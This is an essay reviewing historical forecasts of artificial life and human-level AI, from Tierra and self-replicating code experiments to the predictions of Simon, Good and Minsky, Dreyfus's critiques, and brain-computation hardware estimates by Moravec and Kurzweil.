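This concession matters because money can pay for the steady work that Armstrong and Sotala call grind, but a conceptual breakthrough is an insight. Farmer and Belin didn't estimate how many breakthroughs were needed or how long each would take. The economic argument makes it likely that people will keep trying, but it doesn't show when they will succeed.

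Farmer and Belin were right about at least one requirement, since programs now write other programs. They also expected artificial organisms to evolve extremely rapidly, because people, and later the organisms themselves, could alter an artificial genome on purpose, while natural evolution depends on random mutations. They called this kind of evolution "Lamarckian", after the biologist Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives.

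### Tierra

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Thomas Ray (1991), of the University of Delaware, argued that ordinary machine code is too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change breaks the program. He therefore designed an imaginary computer, Tierra, with a more forgiving language of only 32 instructions. Programs found a piece of code by searching for a matching pattern instead of giving its exact address, much as proteins find each other by shape. Because the programs could run only on Tierra, they couldn't escape and become real viruses.

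Ray wrote one program, 80 instructions long, which measured its own length, reserved a block of memory of that size and copied itself there. He put it in a memory that could hold 60,000 instructions. Programs took turns on the processor, and when the memory was about 80 percent full, a "reaper" began deleting them, mostly old ones and those that made many errors. Tierra also introduced mutations, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

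About 375 programs soon filled the memory, and then parasites appeared. In one case, a mutation made a marker in the middle of a program match the marker at the end, so the program measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could use a neighbour's.

Other programs became immune to these parasites, and some parasites evolved a way around the immunity. "Hyper-parasites" made parasites copy the hyper-parasites' code instead of their own, and drove them to extinction. The hyper-parasites then gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats invaded those groups. All of this evolved from a program Ray had written only to copy itself.

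Tierra's programs had the two features that the computer virus lacked. Ray considered a system alive if it copied itself and was capable of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new things without a built-in limit. He thought his programs qualified. They produced surprises, but past surprises don't prove that more will follow. Ray said that Tierra fell far short of the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms that he hoped to imitate.

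### The open problems of 2000

Nine years later Ray joined Bedau, McCaskill and others in listing fourteen challenges for the field in *Open Problems in Artificial Life*. The paper asked whether evolution in computers has the same potential as evolution in the physical world, and reported that many people thought the digital life of the time fell far short.

Bedau and colleagues also saw potential for "some significant progress" on at least the first ten problems within a decade. It is hard to imagine a decade of research that would have proved this wrong. For one problem, however, they made a calculation. Simulating a single-celled organism molecule by molecule through its whole life cycle would take about 10¹⁵ times as much computation as the large simulations of 2000. That is about fifty doublings, which they expected this century if computers kept improving at the recent rate. Fifty doublings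 would take until 2075 at one every eighteen months, or until 2100 at one every two years. Even then, the result would be a simulation of a known organism, whereas Farmer and Belin had forecast new organisms.

Another challenge was to get life to arise from a lifeless artificial chemistry in a computer. Bedau and colleagues said in advance that it would not be enough for self-copying programs to appear in a memory full of random instructions. The programs would also have to produce and maintain their own internal organisation and the boundaries between themselves and their surroundings.

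### Self-copying programs from random code

Farmer and Belin mention an early system in which primitive self-copying programs arose from partly random beginnings. Much larger experiments followed in the 2020s. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (*Computational Life*, 2024) filled a computer memory with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. They repeatedly joined two programs end to end, let the combined program run and rewrite itself, and split it in two. They set no goal and rewarded nothing. In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds.

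Self-replicating programs arose about as often without random mutations as with them, and very rarely in the first 128 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that they arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

Two of these researchers and three new colleagues later revised that conclusion in *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The earlier experiments had detected self-copying programs only once they had taken over, but the new ones could detect the first one directly. It appeared after an average of 5 million programs tested when programs interacted, and about 29 million when the researchers drew programs completely at random. When they instead drew about half the bytes from the language's few working instructions, the number fell to 450,000, and a further small adjustment cut it to 94,000. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to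 find self-copying programs, though it was necessary for them to spread.

These figures give the waiting time for a self-copying program to arise, which no one knows for the origin of life in chemistry. But they don't carry over from one programming language to another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest self-copying program they could write took 60 bytes. None arose by chance in that language, and none arose even after billions of executions in a variant that needed only 25 bytes. A handwritten self-copying program took over readily in both languages.

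The experiments also fail the test that Bedau and colleagues set in 2000, because the researchers imposed the 64-byte boundaries themselves by cutting the programs apart after every run. In other experiments, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used one long memory without divisions. Self-copying code still appeared, but it had no boundary.

### Evolution that keeps producing novelty

Programs that copy themselves might still stop evolving while they are simple, as Barricelli's numbers did. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, tested whether self-copying programs that arose from random bytes could also learn to perform a task. They divided 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 separate niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as a quadratic. A program that got the right answers had a better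 chance of interacting with others, but it still had to copy itself without help.

The first successful programs used all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved problems fell as they spread. Later, programs that needed only a few bytes for copying replaced them. These were also more likely to survive a mutation. This is encouraging for Farmer and Belin, because evolution itself made the programs more robust. However, the new programs relied on the processor's built-in instruction for copying a block of memory. When the researchers removed that instruction and similar ones, programs evolved a copying loop instead, but this took much longer.

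Without contact between niches, programs solved only the linear polynomials. When 5 percent of pairings drew a partner from anywhere in the population, solutions to easy problems could spread and become starting points for harder ones. Barricelli had used much the same remedy in the 1950s. It worked better here, but Cicala and colleagues still found a limit, partly because 32 bytes leave little room for complex programs. A larger version with 64 niches solved sixth-degree polynomials. The researchers had chosen all the problems beforehand.

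In a comparison experiment, the system copied the programs itself and solved more of the hard problems. This is another difficulty for the economic argument, because a company that wants useful programs has no obvious reason to make them reproduce on their own if it gets better results by copying them itself.

An arms race might keep evolution going without a fixed list of problems. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) with Core War, a 1984 game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. A language model rewrote the programs, and each new champion had to compete against all the earlier ones. This is close to what Farmer and Belin meant by Lamarckian evolution, since the changes were attempts at improvement rather than random errors.

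Programs evolved against a single opponent beat or tied with only about 28 percent of human-written programs on average. Over successive rounds of the arms race, the champions did better against human-written programs they had never met, and one beat 80 percent of them. But across 96 separate runs, the champions came to behave more alike, even though their code stayed just as varied. The effect was weak, and Kumar and colleagues could see it only by combining many runs. It suggests that an arms race can lead towards one good general strategy instead of endless new ones.

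Researchers also disagree about how to recognise open-ended evolution. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports no full consensus on a definition and notes that some measures make sense only in Avida, a later system similar to Tierra. *TerraLingua* (2026) points out that most definitions require researchers to choose in advance what they will track, even though an open-ended system should produce kinds of novelty that nobody thought to track.

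Researchers can use another program to measure whether a simulation is producing anything new. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses an image-recognition model to compare each frame of a simulation with earlier frames, and the score rises when the new frame looks different. This score is easy to compute, but a picture can keep changing without anything in it becoming more complex.

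### Whether a program can be alive

Some people might not accept that a program was alive even if it never stopped evolving. Critics say a simulated organism doesn't really eat, grow or die, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. This resembles Searle's objection that simulating a mind doesn't create one.

Ray replied that he wanted "to synthesize rather than simulate life". A Tierra program actually copies itself and competes with other programs for limited memory and processor time, rather than representing some other organism the way a weather program represents a storm. Farmer and Belin add that our bodies replace most of their cells many times, so we must remain the same organism because of the pattern, not the particular material. They also point out that a computer virus uses real electricity to change a real disk.

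The reply is convincing for reproduction and evolution, because copying a program produces another program, unlike simulating a storm, which doesn't produce a storm. It is less convincing for metabolism. Ray compares processor time to energy, but his programs don't collect energy or use it to build the computer they run on. He also comes close to the critics' view when he explains why Tierra is safe, describing programs on an imaginary computer as "nothing more than data" on the real one.

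This dispute affects the forecast because Farmer and Belin promised organisms that would be alive under any reasonable definition. A biologist who thinks that living things must build their own bodies from raw materials could deny that any program described here is alive, however well it evolved. The same biologist might have to accept the lunar factory as alive if its machines could both mine their own aluminium and pass on mutations.

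## Early dates for thinking machines and the assumptions behind them

Most early AI researchers expected to work out how people think and write a program that did the same, rather than evolve a mind as Ray evolved his parasites. Between 1957 and 1970, Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would match or surpass human thought, mostly within a few decades. These forecasts are now standard examples of how badly experts can misjudge AI. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the originals and found that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known ones.

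### Simon's ten and twenty years

Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, spoke at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the talk as joint work with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon said that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He put no number on "visible". He did give ten years for four narrower achievements:

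1. A computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition".
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

The chess forecast is the easiest to check. In 1968 the strongest programs were still well below master level, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an online collection of AI predictions. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997, about thirty years after Simon's deadline. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Herbert Simon* quotes an acquaintance who remembers laughing at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess", though he misremembers the date of the talk as 1956.

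The theorem forecast depends on what counts as "important" and "new", and some experts applied both words loosely. A geometry program proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. W. Ross Ashby, a leading figure in the field, wrote that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had failed to notice this proof. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), traced the proof to Pappus, around AD 300, and pointed out that the theorem was elementary.

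In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The surrounding passage is about which jobs people would still have, although the sentence looks like a forecast of human-level AI by 1980 when read on its own. Simon used the economic principle of comparative advantage to argue that people would keep the work in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as operating earth-moving equipment on rough ground, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. He expected people to be only "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's day-to-day work.

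Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant anything like human-level AI. The context does show that Simon wasn't predicting the end of human work. It is weaker evidence that he expected machines to be less capable than people, because comparative advantage still applies when machines can do every job, and he began the famous sentence with the word "technologically". Taken literally, his prediction had failed by 1980.

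### Good's receding dates

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, gave dates four times in eleven years.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, so between 1972 and 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that reaches the level of "the baby Newton and better", then an explosion in science | 1978 |
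| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine" | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

The 1959 range applied only if somebody built the brain within the next hundred years, which Good thought "odds on", or more likely than not. If, for example, he thought the chance of that was 60 percent, and was 70 percent sure of his range if it happened, he would have given only a 42 percent chance of a machine between 1972 and 1989.

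Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how a thinking machine might be developed. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms appeared only in the last million, so the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would cost many times more, and one equal to a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. From the number of neurons in the brain, Good estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He also offered a date, 1978, "for what it is worth", without a calculation or margin of error.

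Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He expected that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve enough to attract large grants for further development, so he seems to have abandoned the 1978 date by 1965. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, moved the date again. He argued there, in a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), that the subject deserved attention even if the chance of an early arrival was small.

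Between 1959 and 1970, I. J. Good moved the centre of his estimate from 1979 to 1994, which put the machine 24 years away instead of 20. He may have done so partly because his target had become more ambitious. Even so, no ultraintelligent machine had been built by 2004, the end of his last range.

Good's prediction of how such a machine would be made was much better. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network and to be taught much like a child, with rewards and punishments. Its mind would be grown, and today's leading AI systems are likewise large neural networks that people train.

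### Minsky and the *Life* article

Marvin Minsky of MIT said in 1961, when he was 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but "may" makes the statement almost impossible to refute. In 1967 he went further and said he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that deadline passed between 1992 and 1997 without the prediction coming true.

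At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer from the 1950s, could eventually read even handwriting faster than a person. He gave no date, and John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

Minsky denied making the forecast most often quoted under his name. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in "from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being", able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Other researchers supposedly thought this was a little wishful and estimated fifteen years.

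Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the laboratory was changing computers and had never demonstrated the robot to him. Muehlhauser found many errors that are easy to check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also wrote that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, when it could barely get along a straight corridor.

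Minsky later said he had actually agreed with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, who thought an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. This is weaker evidence than the rebuttal, because the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981, when caution was more popular. Nobody can now establish what Minsky told Darrach, so neither the quotation nor the "fifteen years", which Darrach also reported, should count as Minsky's forecast.

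### Chess as the core of intelligence

None of these forecasters showed how he derived his date from the state of the art. Histories of the field and the researchers' own papers suggest that three technical assumptions made a few decades seem long enough.

According to a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, early researchers were sure that anyone who understood great chess would have reached "the core of human intellectual behavior" and could apply the same principles elsewhere. I. J. Good was more careful. He valued chess programs because they helped people understand AI without being too hard to write, and he suggested shuffling the pieces at the start so that a machine couldn't win with memorised openings.

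In 1956 a chess program at Los Alamos beat a beginner on a reduced board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw announced a more elaborate program in 1958, but Dreyfus found that it had played only a few games, all poorly. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Chess was difficult for programs because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with each move. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking two moves ahead for each side means checking 810,000 sequences, and looking three moves ahead means checking 729 million. A program therefore has to ignore most possibilities, and nobody had found reliable rules of thumb, or heuristics, for choosing which to ignore.

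Dreyfus argued that good chess players avoid this problem. A player notices that a rook is undefended, and only then starts calculating what to do. The rest of the board guides the player's attention even though the player doesn't examine it piece by piece. Dreyfus called this "fringe consciousness" and thought programs couldn't have it.

Dreyfus was right about how people play, and about the programs of 1965, but he was wrong to think that chess required playing that way. He expected that there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. Deep Blue won mainly by calculation, examining around 200 million positions a second. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's, had warned in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay republished by The Daily Papert, that being unable to imagine how an algorithm could do something is no reason to believe that none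 can.

Deep Blue was just as bad for the assumption about chess. A machine had beaten the world champion, and it couldn't do anything else.

### Understanding thought well enough to copy it

The second assumption was that people would soon know how they think. According to a 1994 history by Harvey Newquist, most early researchers considered this a minor problem that would take a matter of years to solve. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon already offered a theory of the processes people use and the mechanisms that carry them out.

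To test such theories, Newell and Simon used a program called the General Problem Solver, which repeatedly looks for a step that brings it closer to its goal. They asked someone to think aloud while solving logic problems, and compared the transcript with the program's steps. They reported that the program completely explained the person's behaviour, with five exceptions.

Dreyfus thought the exceptions were the interesting part. At one point the person realised that he had applied a rule too widely and corrected himself. The program did nothing equivalent. Elsewhere the program took steps that the person never mentioned, and Newell and Simon supposed that he had taken them unconsciously. Dreyfus objected that they were using their theory to fill gaps in the evidence for it. This seems a fair criticism, since almost any transcript would fit the program if researchers could add unconscious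 steps wherever they needed them.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had raised a more basic difficulty in 1961. A computer can in principle imitate any other machine, including the brain if the brain is a machine, but somebody has to describe that machine exactly first. Nobody could describe the brain's circuitry or even how its parts worked. The imitation might also run very slowly.

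Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, but he denied that this showed thinking to be a series of steps that a programmer could find and write down. A device might process information by letting a chemical solution settle into equilibrium. A computer could calculate the result by solving equations in many small steps, although the liquid takes no such steps. A brain could likewise be simulated in steps that it doesn't take itself.

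People still don't understand thought well enough to write it as a program. Many tasks turned out not to require that understanding, because a neural network can learn them from examples without anyone writing the rules. Good partly anticipated this in 1965, when he suggested that designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning because the network would "largely take care of it".

### From small problems to large ones

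The third assumption was that a program for solving small problems is the first stage of a program for solving large ones. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that "only moderate extrapolation is required" from existing programs to reach the problem-solving power they had forecast. They had some reason for confidence, since their program Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

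Dreyfus found early success followed by stagnation in one area after another. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, who led the work on the geometry program, wrote that few experts would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. In August 1957 Edwin Reifler expected a device within about two years that could read a whole page at a glance. Two years later the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel reported that the best estimates had risen to five years, and in 1963 the translation researcher Anthony Oettinger still foresaw only machines that read very uniform type.

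Machine translation received the most funding. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. Bar-Hillel explained that the early researchers had quickly solved many problems, but only the simplest ones, and that the few that remained were very hard.

Feigenbaum and another AI researcher, Julian Feldman, defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by that standard, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the Moon.

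Simon (1973) kept the assumption. He argued that no real boundary separates well-structured problems, such as logic puzzles, from ill-structured ones, and he saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems needed new kinds of process. Newell had admitted in 1962 that most of the problems in organising problem-solving programs remained at least partly unsolved. He increasingly worked on the limitations that kept the early programs from becoming a general theory of the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997).

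Dreyfus was right about search programs, but his comparison with the tree fits AI as a whole less well, because neural networks improved greatly with more data and computing power. A forecaster in 1965 could not have predicted this from the logic programs.

### What digital computers turned out to do

Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and made a rough forecast for each. He thought rote association and simple formal tasks, such as draughts and elementary logic, suited computers. He expected only a little progress on complex formal tasks, such as chess and go. He called everyday activities without definite rules, including ordinary language and the recognition of distorted patterns, "totally intractable" for digital computers. He gave no dates, but he thought the limit of what these machines could do might be near.

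Dreyfus's arguments about language relied on Bar-Hillel's example of the sentence "The box was in the pen," said of a boy looking for his toy box. A reader knows that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, because people know, in effect, an infinite number of facts. Dreyfus added that people use their goals and the situation to make a sentence only as precise as they need, whereas a computer would have to remove every ambiguity.

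Language models now translate this sentence correctly. Digital computers also recognise faces and handwriting and beat the best players at go. So Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could do, although much of his diagnosis was right. He wrote that the only way to get a computer to understand and translate language was to program it to learn about the world, and the systems that eventually worked do learn. But he didn't think learning would solve the problem, because he believed it depended on the same human abilities.

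Muehlhauser calls Dreyfus's 1965 report largely correct about the AI of its time and impressive in hindsight. He says that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. This reading is a little generous, because Dreyfus also wrote that machines able to handle informal tasks "could not be digital computers", and he recommended long-term work on non-digital machines.

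Shannon's forecast was vague, but it was much closer than Simon's. He suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which components work together in groups and no single one has an easily described function. This describes neural networks well, although engineers now run them on digital chips. Shannon said such a computer might be very difficult to invent. In 1963 he expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve networks for ten or twenty years unless there was a breakthrough in brain science. He thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

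### Taube's argument from Gödel's theorem

In an earlier critique, published in 1961, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that intelligent machines are impossible because they conflict with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The theorem is about formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. If such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, it cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic. A computer also follows fixed rules, so the theorem seems to set a limit on machines that might not apply to people.

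Taube's argument has to account for the human brain, which is intelligent and doesn't violate the theorem. Either the brain also works by rules, in which case the limit hasn't prevented intelligence, or it works in some other way, which Taube would have to show separately. Muehlhauser found no answer to this in the chapters he read. Someone who agrees with Penrose would say the brain doesn't work by rules, but the theorem alone doesn't establish that. Intelligence also doesn't require the ability to prove every truth of arithmetic, since people can't do that, and a machine could do any office job without it.

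Taube also argued that translation needs intuition, which computers lack. Dreyfus's view of language was similar, but Taube gave much less support for his. Taube also seems to have argued that machines can't learn, while admitting that some programs had learned to play draughts. Dreyfus's objections were more useful to forecasters, who could watch whether researchers were changing the particular methods he criticized.

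### One peak of optimism about human-level AI

Muehlhauser read several histories of AI as well as the original forecasts, and concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they remembered how the first forecasts had turned out. His account differs from the usual history, in which researchers promise thinking machines, fail, lose their funding and then make the same promises again.

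Even when optimism was at its peak, some researchers were unconvinced. Pierce told McCarthy that he was "not at all converted", and in a 1972 survey the largest group of computer scientists put human-level systems more than fifty years away. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable. The researchers who wrote them may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky, and sceptics had less reason to publish a date.

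The histories disagree about when the retreat began. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported no immediate prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the government cancelled its translation funding. The Lighthill report of 1973 led Britain to end support for AI research at all but two universities. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". These accounts are compatible because a field can regain funding without reviving its old forecasts.

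Most of the money spent on AI in the 1980s went into expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to a narrow task. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Some of the publicity went beyond narrow tasks. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were close to giving computers genuine intelligence, but most of the article was about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. In 1984, before the crash, senior AI researchers on a panel warned of an "AI winter" if expectations rose too high.

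The forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men had tried to work out when computers would be as powerful as the brain, and their predictions had little to do with expert systems.

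## Dates calculated from the computing power of the brain

The calculation behind dates like Moravec's and Waltz's has three steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a brain carries out per second.
2. Extend the past growth of computing power into the future.
3. Read off the year in which a computer reaches the brain's figure.

The method is appealing because engineers have decades of data on computing power, while nobody has comparable data on how well people understand thought. It gives a date only for the hardware, so a forecaster who wants a date for a mind also has to assume that somebody will have the right program by then.

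### Farmer and Belin's calculation

Farmer and Belin made a short version of this calculation in the 1990 paper where they judged the computer virus against their marks of life. They guessed that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons, each switching at 100 bits per second, for a total of 10¹² bits per second. For memory they allowed 100 bits per neuron, or about 125 gigabytes, less than many phones now hold. Computers had become roughly 1,000 times more powerful every twenty years, doubling in power about every two years. Farmer and Belin concluded that a computer would match the brain in about 2025, although just before this they give the date as about 2030, when they expected computers to be a million times as powerful as in 1990.

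They don't say how powerful a computer was in 1990, but their dates imply a figure. At their rate, computing power grows about 180,000-fold in thirty-five years, so parity in 2025 implies a 1990 computer that handled 5.6 million bits per second, and parity in 2030 implies one that handled 1 million. Either would have been slow even then. A Cray supercomputer of the time could do over two billion arithmetic operations per second on 64-bit numbers. If each operation counts as 64 bits, that is more than 10¹¹ bits per second, and at the same growth rate supercomputers would have overtaken the brain in the mid-1990s. The conversion is crude, but it shows how much the predicted date depends on which computer the forecaster starts from.

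It is also unclear what counts as an operation in a brain. Farmer and Belin counted the switching of whole neurons. Counting every connection between neurons gives a figure thousands of times higher, and simulating the chemistry inside each cell would take far more operations still.

The same problem comes up with much simpler organisms. Farmer and Belin thought that the computers of 1990 might already be able to simulate the essential information processing of a bacterium. Ten years later, the molecule-by-molecule simulation described by Bedau and colleagues was still about fifty doublings of computing power away. At one doubling every two years, the choice between these two levels of detail changes the forecast date by about a century.

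### What a wrong estimate costs

Farmer and Belin admitted that their estimate of the brain's computing power could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. They didn't think this mattered much, because an error that large would move the date by only twenty years.

To see why, suppose that today's computers have power C, that their power doubles every D years, and that the brain has power B. After t years, computers have power C × 2^(t/D). This equals B when

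t = D × log₂(B/C).

If the brain is really k times as powerful as the forecaster thought, kB replaces B. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

t = D × log₂(B/C) + D × log₂(k).

If an estimate of the brain's computing power is too low by a factor of k, and available computing power doubles every D years, the forecast date moves later by D × log₂(k) years. With a two-year doubling time, a tenfold underestimate delays the date by about seven years, a thousandfold one by about twenty and a millionfold one by about forty. An overestimate by the same factor moves the date earlier by the same amount.

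This rule is useful, and it explains why people who disagree widely about the brain's computing power can still give similar dates. But an error of a factor of 1,000 still moves the date by twenty years, so a forecaster in 1990 who was unsure by that much in either direction should have given a range from 2005 to 2045.

The rule also assumes a doubling time, and an error there is more serious because it changes the whole wait proportionally, while an error about the brain shifts the date by a fixed number of years. Parity in 2025 requires a little over 17 doublings at two years each. If each doubling takes three years, parity comes in 2042, and if each takes eighteen months, it comes in 2016.

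The growth rate still depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series from a research group that tracks AI, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. At 2.6-fold a year, capacity doubles in under nine months, and a thousandfold error would shift a forecast by only about seven years. However, part of that growth comes from companies buying more chips, whereas Farmer and Belin had in mind improvement in a single machine.

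### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's connections

Farmer and Belin cite Moravec for a more detailed treatment. In a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, instead of a count of neurons. He chose the retina because engineers had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of an image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

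This method is cleverer than multiplying neurons by a guessed speed, since it compares tissue and computer on the same task. Its weak step is the last one, which assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful computing per gram as the retina, and that programmers could match it as efficiently as they match the retina if they knew what it did.

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from the connections between its neurons. He assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second at every connection. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure and 20,000 times Farmer and Belin's.

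| Forecast | Brain's power per second | Expected date for the hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Virginia Tech built one for about $5 million in 2003 |
| Farmer and Belin, 1990 | 10¹² bits | About 2025 | A supercomputer passed 10¹² arithmetic operations by 1997, and a graphics card did so in 2008 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions | Cheap machines in the 2020s | A $1,600 graphics card reached about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations in 2022 |
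| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations | A $1,000 computer in about 2020 | A $700 graphics card of 2020 managed about 3 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations |

The units aren't interchangeable, and a graphics card reaches its top speed only on work that can be split into many identical pieces. Still, Moravec's hardware forecasts were very accurate. Kurzweil's was too optimistic by a factor of several hundred, and Farmer and Belin's was far too late, judging by their own estimate of the brain's computing power.

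In 1988 Moravec expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by 2030. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of that power tenfold but kept roughly the same date, which was possible partly because computers were by then improving faster.

### Whether the program follows the hardware

The Virginia Tech machine of 2003 had the computing power that Moravec had once thought a brain needed, but nobody had a program that would make it think. If a powerful enough computer were all anyone needed, as the strongest version of the hardware premise holds, an artificial mind should have appeared that year.

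Armstrong and Sotala call this kind of argument "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They regard Moore's law as perhaps the ultimate example of grind, because the work of many engineers in many fields averages out to fairly predictable growth. Anyone who predicts AI from chips alone is assuming that AI also takes only grind and no new insight.

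They also suggest testing such a model by imagining a slightly different history, in which only things the model leaves out have changed, and asking whether its forecast would still have held. Moore's law does well on this test because it seems to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

The step from hardware to minds is weaker. The calculation ignores algorithms, so for a given rate of hardware progress it produces the same date no matter when the necessary algorithms are discovered. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. If nobody had thought of it, or of anything as good, until 2037, chips could still have improved almost as fast for most of that time, but it is hard to believe that AI would have reached the same point by 2026.

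A defender of the method would say that the supposition is unrealistic, because with so much cheap computing available, someone would have found a design that used it. Armstrong and Sotala allow that if several different insights could each lead to AI, the timing of any one matters less, but they wanted good grounds for believing that there are several.

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs had run at around a million instructions per second from the 1960s until about 1990, because as computers got cheaper, researchers chose to have their own machines instead of faster ones. Once programs had more computing power in the 1990s, they rapidly improved at reading text, recognising speech and playing chess. On this account, a shortage of computing power explains a good part of the disappointment after Simon's and Minsky's forecasts. This seems right about chess, but it doesn't show how long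 it would take to develop the programs that were still missing.

Forecasters have allowed different amounts of time between the arrival of the hardware and that of the software. Farmer and Belin treated software as the more severe limit and put fully developed artificial life in the middle of the century, some 25 years after their date for the hardware. Kurzweil allowed about nine years. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain's computing power by 2020. In a statement quoted by Armstrong and Sotala, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which, "by 2029". He expected researchers to develop the program by scanning the brain in enough detail to work out its methods and copy them.

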